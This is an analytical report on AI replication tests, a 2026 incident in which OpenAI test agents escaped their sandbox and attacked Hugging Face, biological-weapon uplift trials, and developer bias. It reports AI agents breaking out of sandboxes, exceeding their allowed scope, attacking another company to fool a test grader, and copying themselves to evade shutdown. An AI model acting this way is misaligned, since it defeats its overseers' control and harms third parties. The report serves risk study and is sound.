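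Opus's success rate at replication rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. But the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model. Each copy would have only Qwen's abilities, so Opus 4.6's high success rate would not carry over when the copies tried to replicate. To spread itself, Opus would first have to steal its own weights from Anthropic.

The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then reached a machine in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped the experiment.

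The targets were easy because each had one simple, deliberate weakness and no other defenses, and the researchers had arranged for each copy to find the next target. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring (Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*).

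Two later studies found similar abilities and limits. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes an agent that found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and then replicated about 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37% for the full sequence. The researchers had given the agent ready-made tools for the copying step, so the 88% probably overstates what it could do alone.

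In October Anthropic published experiments on poorly secured household gadgets, such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. Small models could do the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some of the security steps. Anthropic warned that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate (KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*).

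Instead of escaping onto the internet, an AI system could start unauthorized copies of itself inside the company that built it, where the weights and computing power already are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" but could not make them robust against a serious effort to remove them. METR expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months. The companies cooperated voluntarily and could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, so the findings may be biased in their favor.

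Together, the tests show that AI systems can already replicate against weak targets and that the main ability they still lack is resisting a determined defender. In 2023, the skeptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration said they would worry about an AI system that could both copy itself and avoid shutdown. Current systems fall short of that, but they are much closer than they were then.

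Two of the leading developers have stopped treating replication as a reason to hold back a model. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication into a research category that no longer affects releases. The companies may think that their other thresholds, such as those for cyberattacks, cover the danger, but they relaxed their rules on replication while models were becoming much better at it.

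### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a real incident, not a staged demonstration. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. The model that contributed most to the incident was an unreleased research model, which OpenAI ran with fewer safeguards than it uses for its products.

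OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to message each other anyway. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI gave them access to its records but did not pay them.

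The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked and how to fool it, though news reports often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other, but the agents expected the scorer to reject answers that they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack did not help them.

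OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. It discovered on July 20 that its agents were responsible (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

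This was not autonomous replication. The agents gained access to other organizations' computers, which is one part of it, but the published accounts do not describe them copying their weights there and running independent copies. The models behind the agents still ran on OpenAI's computers. The attack on Hugging Face faded on July 12 partly because many agents' runs had ended, and OpenAI could stop the rest by shutting down the test. Shutting down the test would not have stopped independent copies running elsewhere.

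### Two readings of the incident

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot" that highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. The company paused one stage of training on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. But the pause was partial, and in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which reporters described as a "generational leap" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

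LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes and called the incident "totally preventable", and much of OpenAI's evidence supports him. Its staff had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

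LeCun's claim that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" is harder to defend. OpenAI had asked them to solve set problems, not to attack another company. One agent wrote that using Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope", and the group went ahead anyway. A few others refused to take part because they considered it unethical. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents that joined generally recognized that the attack was out of bounds but thought it would help the group. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about.

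Anthropic then looked for similar cases in its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three in which a model had broken into another organization's systems (Pixel Envy's *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure*). This makes it harder to treat the July attack as one company's mistake. But LeCun had said that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity, and poorly secured tests at a second lab are also consistent with his view. The break-ins were also rare, at about one in 47,000 runs.

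Everyone agrees that the sandbox failed, but not on what will happen once companies build better ones. LeCun's reading implies that competent engineering will solve the problem, while Altman's reaction makes more sense if increasingly capable models will keep finding new ways out. Someone could test this by giving the same research model the same impossible tasks in a sandbox that independent security experts had approved, with monitoring switched on. The evidence would favor LeCun if the agents gave up or stayed inside, and Altman if they still broke out or if later models did so during ordinary work.

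The exact instructions that OpenAI gave the agents would also help in assessing LeCun's description of them as obedient, but, as Forlini points out, OpenAI has not published them. His description is more plausible if the instructions encouraged the agents to succeed by any means, and much less plausible if they told the agents to stay within the test environment.

OpenAI's hundredfold improvement can support either side. As a rough illustration, suppose the ChatGPT safeguards had cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven. Seven agents might have achieved very little, since the attack depended on hundreds of them sharing discoveries. But a single agent started the message board that brought the others together. How a developer weighs these possibilities will depend partly on how likely it thought the danger was before the incident.

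### Would replication be catastrophic?

The strongest argument that an AI system's escape and replication would be catastrophic is that nobody could undo it. A company can turn off a model on its own servers, but once copies are spread across many owners and countries, someone has to find and disable every one. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, warns that a rogue AI could soon copy itself to thousands of computers and become impossible to shut down. Unlike ordinary malicious software, it could also work out on its own how to break into unfamiliar devices.

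Copies that were not dangerous when they escaped could become dangerous later, and they could also become richer. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compares escaped agents to "ticking time bombs" that might become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving themselves. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and come to resemble "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies".

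The best argument against the danger is that replication does no great harm by itself. Self-spreading malicious software has existed for decades and has been costly, but it has not threatened civilization. A copy of an open-weight model can do only what the original can, and anyone can already download the original. Powerful models also need powerful hardware. The smaller Qwen models in the Palisade test ran on a specialized data-center chip, and owners of such chips are likely to notice someone else using them. Anthropic expects replicating systems to spread slowly and to depend on poorly secured machines. Clymer and colleagues say the spread of AI abilities may also strengthen defenses, but they are unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

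A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. If a copy can attack n computers in that time and succeeds with probability s, the population grows when n × s is greater than 1. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6% of attempts on the third machine in the chain, so a copy with that success rate would need about 17 attempts to replace itself. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33%, it would need about three. O'Reilly argues that monitoring would make both n and s much lower in practice. Ladish expects s to rise as models improve, and nobody has measured n outside a laboratory.

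Even a growing population of copies would be mostly a costly nuisance unless the copies could do something much worse than spread, so the case for catastrophe depends heavily on self-improvement. Clymer and colleagues call rapid AI self-improvement a speculative hypothesis, and it might require far more computing power than escaped agents could get. They define a dangerous level of self-improvement as one that needs "little compute", by which they mean up to 100 times what leading developers use to train a model. A network of hijacked ovens and TV boxes would have far less computing power than that.

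But an escaped agent may not need to improve itself if people are publishing better models. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent chose on its own to download the model's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on. It downloaded the same model it had been told to copy, but it could have fetched a newer one in much the same way. A population of weak copies could then become more capable whenever a developer released a stronger open-weight model, even if that developer had never let an agent escape.

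## Does AI meaningfully help would-be makers of biological weapons?

AI models now help beginners a great deal with written problems in biology, but the largest laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit from mid-2025 models. Models have improved since then. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that one of its models could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. Developers still haven't agreed on how to decide how much help is too much.

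Uplift is harder to test than autonomous replication. Researchers can watch an AI system copy itself, but they cannot have people try to build a real biological weapon with AI's help, so they measure something safer and estimate the uplift from that.

### How researchers measure uplift

Researchers often express uplift as a ratio of success rates. If 10% of people complete a task using only the internet and 15% complete it using both the internet and AI, the uplift is 1.5.

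Knowledge tests, which compare a model's score on exam questions with experts' scores, are the cheapest way to gather evidence. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But these tests don't measure how well a person can use the model, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

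In planning exercises, participants write a plan for a hypothetical attack, some with AI and some with only the internet, and specialists grade the plans. Nobody makes anything, so these exercises can't show whether someone who wrote a good plan could carry it out.

Laboratory trials are the most realistic way to test whether AI helps people make biological weapons. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI on safe procedures that resemble the ones a weapon maker would need. But the organizers supply the building, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The trials are also slow, so by the time results appear, better models have usually replaced the ones participants used.

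A study can't measure uplift without a comparison group that has only the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) criticizes an early exercise for lacking one. Small groups of students questioned chatbots about biological attacks, and the organizers concluded that chatbots would make dangerous agents widely accessible. They had not checked how much the students could have found with a search engine.

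### Whose ability, by how much, and compared with what?

The main American developers have all written capability thresholds for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several of them, compared its members' wording as of May 2025 in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*. For each policy, the table shows the threshold that deals most directly with helping non-experts. Some policies cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together.

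| Developer | Whose ability? | How much help, and with what? | Compared with what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Material uplift" that lets them "reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with basic science or engineering backgrounds | "Significantly assist" them in obtaining, producing or deploying a CBRN weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
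| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | "Significantly assist", giving a "substantial increase" in ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | "Sufficient" ability to succeed at complex biological or chemical work | Research and tools currently available |
| Microsoft ("High" level) | Someone with moderate skill, such as a science degree | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known CBRN threat | Not stated |
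| OpenAI ("High" level) | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |

The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus here, and the policies share a basic idea, but small differences in wording can change whether the same model crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to resources instead of training, so it could cover a skilled biologist with very little money, whom OpenAI's "High" level would leave out. Amazon's threshold requires help with both production and deployment, while Anthropic's 2025 wording required only one. A model that helped people make a weapon but not release it could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's.

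Anthropic has since moved closer to Amazon on this point. Its 2026 threshold for known weapons, CB-1 in *CB Threat Models*, covers significant help to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

The baseline matters just as much. Suppose each new model gives 10% more help than the best one already available. A developer that compares each release with the tools of the day, including earlier AI models, will never see a significant increase, even though ten such releases multiply the help by about 2.6. Comparing each release with the tools of 2021 would show that increase, but this fixed baseline could also make a company restrict a model that adds nothing to what anyone can already download.

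None of the policies in the table quantifies "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledges that developers must therefore judge for themselves how much uplift is acceptable, and that this makes companies hard to compare.

As an invented example, suppose that ten groups try to make a weapon over a decade and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI. If AI multiplies that chance by 1.4, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.014. One developer could call this increase insignificant because people would almost certainly never notice the difference. Another could call it significant because, if a successful attack killed a million people, the extra 0.004 would mean 4,000 more expected deaths. The two developers would agree on all the numbers but disagree about whether the increase is significant.

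"Significant" is also a statistical term for a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. A small study can miss a large effect, so a result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the help was insignificant in the sense the thresholds use.

### The null results of 2024

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the best-known early study in 2024. It assigned 45 people with varied expertise to groups that planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The groups with the model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI then ran a similar test of GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates and also found no statistically significant uplift.

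Peppin and colleagues used these results as part of the skeptics' case. They concluded that the language models of 2024 did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access alone. Three of the researchers worked at the AI developer Cohere or its research arm and one at Mistral AI, so this view came partly from inside the industry.

Peppin and colleagues' larger argument is that finding information is only an early step in the long chain from forming the intention to releasing the weapon. Later steps require materials, equipment and practiced skill, and the researchers cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They also thought the research was immature, because the studies were small and the same contractor had taken part in three of the four they compared.

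If the studies were too small to establish a danger, however, they also could not rule one out. Peppin and colleagues did not claim that future models would be safe, and they asked for studies that follow the whole chain of steps leading to a biological weapon.

RAND's result is now mainly of historical interest because the study tested models from 2023. Anthropic later ran its own trials, which gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company reported that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet. It treated this as an update to the earlier null result, but acknowledged that written plans are an imperfect guide to what people could actually do.

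### The precautions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included automatic filters that block a narrow range of dangerous biological information. Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons, though it did not say the model had crossed its threshold.

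OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as "High" in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. (In both cases the company chose the more burdensome reading of unclear evidence, which matters for whether self-interest bends such judgments.)

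These decisions depended on the burden of proof as well as the test results. When the evidence is unclear, a developer that needs proof of danger before it acts will release the model without extra safeguards, while one that needs proof of safety will add them. The scientists in Beijing wanted developers to bear this burden. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted a limited version of this for biology, but under policies they had written themselves, and nothing obliged other companies to do the same.

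### Trials of novices

Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, tested novices on computer-based biology tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked either with AI or without it throughout. Some tasks took up to 13 hours.

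Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% without AI. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

Two other findings suggest that the participants could have got more out of the models. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. And on a design task where participants received the most important paper at the start, AI made no significant difference, possibly because much of its usual benefit comes from finding the right material. Still, Zhang and colleagues tested only work that people can do on a computer.

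*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which the nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks, three of which together modeled the main steps of a sensitive procedure. Of the participants, 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the biological filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

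Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks, an analysis they added after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 86% probability that it helps at all. The trial is therefore compatible with AI slightly reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them.

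The trial was less informative than its size suggests. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the main tasks. Given the low success rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Forecasters also overestimated both what novices could do alone and what AI would add. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast success rate was 12% without AI and 27% with it.

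### Was laboratory skill the obstacle?

Skeptics can read the trial as confirming that laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. The participants' opinions support this reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Over the weeks, the AI group's opinion of AI also fell, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

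*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, November 2026) reanalyzes conversations and notebooks from the AI group and gives a different explanation. It focuses on one task in which participants had to choose the right materials and method on a computer before doing anything by hand. Sixty people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. But many had also requested wrong materials, and the notebooks show that only 29 used a workable combination in their last attempt.

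Twelve people succeeded at this task, which is 21% of the 56 who seemed to have chosen correctly but 41% of the 29 who actually had. Many of the others had failed before their manual skill mattered, often after a model gave them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

This weakens the skeptics' reading of the trial but doesn't overturn it. Of the 29 people who had chosen correctly, 17 still failed, and nobody knows how many of the other participants would have succeeded with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues did not repeat the laboratory work with newer models.

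Tacit knowledge may also be a weaker defense if inexperienced people can do basic laboratory work without AI. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people on basic laboratory tasks and saw no uplift from AI, because the participants without it also did surprisingly well. Anthropic found this worrying, since it suggested that inexperience alone might not stop people. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills.

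The Active Site trial partly supports both views. More than half of the internet group completed one of the basic tasks without teaching, but very few people in either group completed all three main tasks. How much protection tacit knowledge offers depends on how many difficult steps an attacker needs, and public evidence on that is limited for good reason.

### The verdicts of 2026

Anthropic's language has become much firmer since 2025. In September 2026 it stated that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, meaning the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Previously, it had said only that it couldn't rule this out for its models. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

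The uncertainty now concerns the next threshold up, CB-2, which covers new weapons. A model reaches it if it can effectively replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of such weapons. When Anthropic assessed the earlier Mythos 5, it decided that the model did not reach the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company revised the threshold during the year, so assessments from different months may have used different wording.

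The most recent test results show how much judgment such a verdict requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's assessment of the model it released in November. In two research exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

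Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major AI releases and often criticizes the companies, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether a model is just below the threshold or far below it. MCNAIR, which reviewed the earlier verdict on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that much of that verdict depended on human experts. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three assessed chemical weapons.

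Other developers' conclusions are harder to compare, and there is much less information about whether they would also classify a model like Mythos 5.1 as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's list covers only its members, so it leaves out SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers. Meta described tests for chemical and biological risk when it released Llama 4 in 2025, but gave no figures.

### Safeguards and the red line

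Whether Anthropic has crossed a red line depends on whether the line applies to the model or to the product people can use. The Beijing statement rules out systems that would "substantially increase" someone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5.1 comes close to that description or meets it, but the company does not offer the model to everyone in that form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that, for the latest version, the public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and approved organizations can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

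If the safeguards work, a malicious user gets much less help than the tests suggest, but they have not always worked. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the protections on 2025 models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters did not cover its contractors' conversations for eleven months. Those users were not the general public, but this was still a large gap at a company that took the danger seriously.

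Developers of open-weight models can't rely on filters of this kind, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without them and retrain it to stop refusing. For these developers, there is little distinction between the model and the product. If an open-weight model reached the level Anthropic describes, its developer would have to keep the weights private, remove the dangerous knowledge before publishing them, or believe that the model's help didn't matter.

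### Have developers already passed the line?

David Manheim, who researches biosecurity and AI risk, argued in early 2026 that models already gave non-experts help with CBRN weapons, which companies had said they would treat as a red line. In his view, the companies responded by arguing about definitions after release. He accepts that no public measurement shows when a model crossed the line, and that the published tests use substitutes for the real task. He sees this as part of the problem, because a gradual increase in ability never produces an obvious moment to stop.

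He also complained that companies give far too little attention to chemical weapons. Anthropic names them in its current thresholds, but the three experts in MCNAIR's review suggest the testing is still limited.

Anthropic's later assessments support Manheim on one important point, because the company now says that its models meaningfully help people with basic training, which is roughly what the 2025 thresholds described. His argument is weaker if the red line concerns real-world outcomes. Models that improve written plans may still not enable anyone to build a weapon, and the only large laboratory trial did not show that they do. The companies can also reply that their policies promised to strengthen safeguards at this threshold, not to stop, and Anthropic and OpenAI did introduce stronger safeguards.

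The two sides agree on much of the evidence. Peppin and colleagues, SecureBio and Anthropic all accept that information alone is not enough to make a weapon and that the early planning studies found no significant uplift. Nobody seriously disputes that models now do very well on knowledge tests, or that the novices in the 2025 trial mostly failed with or without AI. The skeptics concluded in 2024 that models posed no immediate risk, before most of this evidence existed, and some may have changed their minds.

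People still disagree about why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill, better models will help only a little, and the skeptics' main argument holds. If the models gave them bad advice, uplift should grow as the advice improves. Someone could test this by repeating the Active Site trial with the models of late 2026 and enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate. Similar success rates with and without AI would favor the skeptics, while a rate three or four times as high with AI would be very hard for them to explain. If the rate were 1.8 times as high, each developer would still have to decide for itself whether the uplift was "significant", as it does now.

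## Do developers read borderline test results in their own favor?

Developers probably read borderline results in their own favor to some extent, but nobody has shown it directly. In experiments, people who take a side soon judge the evidence in its favor, even when they try to be fair and would earn money for accuracy. There is much less evidence from AI companies. It is mainly decisions that rested on staff opinion, and some costly precautions suggest the opposite.

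Bias can most easily affect how developers judge borderline cases, which are test results or incidents that reasonable readers could place on either side of a threshold. But two developers can respond to the same case in opposite ways without either being biased.

### Disagreement without bias

A developer's prior is the probability it gives a claim before seeing new evidence. Suppose a test gives an alarming result, and two developers agree that the result is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The skeptical developer's prior was 1%, and the worried one's was 20%.

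Both should multiply their odds by five under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. The skeptic's odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of 4.8%. The worried developer's odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, or 55.6%. The table also shows the probabilities after an equally strong reassuring result.

| Developer | Prior | After an alarming result | After a reassuring result |
|---|---|---|---|
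| Skeptical | 1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Worried | 20% | 55.6% | 4.8% |

If both developers stop whenever they put the probability of danger at 10% or more, only the worried one stops after the alarming result. The skeptic correctly raises its estimate almost fivefold but still goes ahead. To reach 10%, it would need a result that is 11 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. With a prior of 0.1%, it would need a result that is 111 times as likely.

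The worried developer's estimate was above 10% before the test, so it was already holding back. It will go ahead only after a reassuring result, while the skeptic will stop only after a very alarming one. A weak or ambiguous result therefore leaves each developer doing what it had already planned, which can look just like bias to an outsider.

More evidence would narrow the disagreement. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise the skeptic's estimate to about 20%, and the skeptic would then stop too. But tests that share a flaw are not independent, so a company that runs similar tests on each new model may learn less from the second result than this calculation assumes.

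Developers can also honestly disagree about how strong the evidence is. LeCun thinks the sandboxes in the Hugging Face incident were badly built. If such sandboxes would fail whether or not models were becoming hard to control, the attack is very weak evidence that control is getting harder.

### What motivated reasoning adds

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which people's wishes pull them toward a particular conclusion. It differs from lying because they believe the conclusion. It also differs from deciding that a risk is worth taking. A company with more to gain from a release may accept a higher probability of disaster, which can produce an incentive gap, but its estimate of that probability should stay the same. In motivated reasoning, what the company stands to lose from an answer changes the estimate itself.

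A developer can read a borderline result in its own favor by giving the evidence too little weight. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 4% chance that its model is dangerous. If it judges an alarming test result to be five times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, its estimate rises to 17% and it stops. If it persuades itself that the result is only twice as likely, perhaps because stopping would delay a launch, its estimate rises to 7.7% and it goes ahead.

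A developer can also demand more proof of results it dislikes. Suppose a test raises the alarm for 80% of dangerous models. A developer accepts every reassuring result, but repeats the test after an alarming one and believes the alarm only if it comes twice. If the errors are independent, it will catch only 64% of dangerous models. Each repeat is easy to defend because tests do give false alarms, but repeating the test only after alarming results biases the outcome toward reassurance.

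In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the psychological research and concluded that people can't believe something just because they want to. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they find one. But their wishes influence which facts and rules come to mind during the search. They don't notice this, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity".

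If Kunda is right, clear results leave little room for bias. A developer couldn't easily persuade itself that Qwen can't copy itself between poorly defended computers, because researchers have seen it do so. But whether Qwen could survive a determined defender is still an open question, and a developer can find respectable reasons for either answer.

Wishes and priors were hard to separate in much of the early research. In a 1965 study, smokers were less persuaded than nonsmokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. This could be wishful thinking, or the smokers may have considered smoking fairly safe before they read the report. In the second case, they resembled the skeptical developer in the table.

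Kunda tried to address this problem in an experiment published in 1987. People read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men's consumption made no such difference, though they presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine beforehand, and they had nothing to fear from the article. Among women, the pattern appeared only when the article described the risks as serious.

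In a later experiment on caffeine and disease, readers with a reason to dislike a study's conclusion rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, but they still recognized which parts of the study were stronger.

Kunda suggested that people who will suffer badly if a cherished belief is wrong may put more effort into justifying it. This was a conjecture that nobody had properly tested in 1990. If it is right, AI developers' fear of a catastrophe that could kill them too could make their reasoning more elaborate without making it more accurate.

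### Experiments that assign people a side

The cleanest way to rule out prior beliefs as the explanation is to assign people a side at random. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues did this in a series of bargaining experiments. Pairs of students negotiated over a lawsuit by an injured motorcyclist who wanted $100,000 from a driver. Both students read the same 27 pages of case material and knew the other had read it too. If they failed to settle within 30 minutes, they had to accept the decision of a judge who had seen the same material. Every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, which reduced their real payoffs.

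Before negotiating, the students guessed what the judge had awarded and could earn a reward for a close guess. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the plaintiffs' guesses were, on average, almost twice as high as the defendants'. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 version of the experiment that varied when students learned which side they would take. Some learned their role before they read the case and made their predictions. Others learned it only afterward, so they could not slant their reading toward their side. The idea was that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

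The researchers concluded from this comparison that the bias itself caused negotiations to fail. Without the comparison, they could not have ruled out that stubbornness made people both more biased and less willing to settle. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. Other researchers replicated the 1995 experiment in 2019.

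AI developers are nearly always in the first condition, because their staff know which company they work for, and usually when the next launch is due, before they see any test results.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found that the effect appears quickly. Over six semesters, he had 391 law students act out a US Supreme Court argument about insider trading and then predict the winner. Each was randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or play a judge. More than half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with less than a fifth of the defendant's advocates. The judges fell in between. Most of the students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case.

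Unlike advocates, a company's safety testers are supposed to investigate rather than take sides. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment closer to the testers' position. Participants investigated an alleged case of cheating on behalf of either the university or the student, with instructions to be fair and objective. Their judgments still leaned toward the side that had appointed them.

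People can also choose a favorable standard of comparison. Babcock and colleagues surveyed teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania and found a self-serving bias in which school districts each side considered comparable. AI developers face a similar choice between measuring uplift against the tools of 2021 and measuring it against whatever is already available, although their choice does not show that they acted for selfish reasons.

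### Remedies that failed and one that sometimes worked

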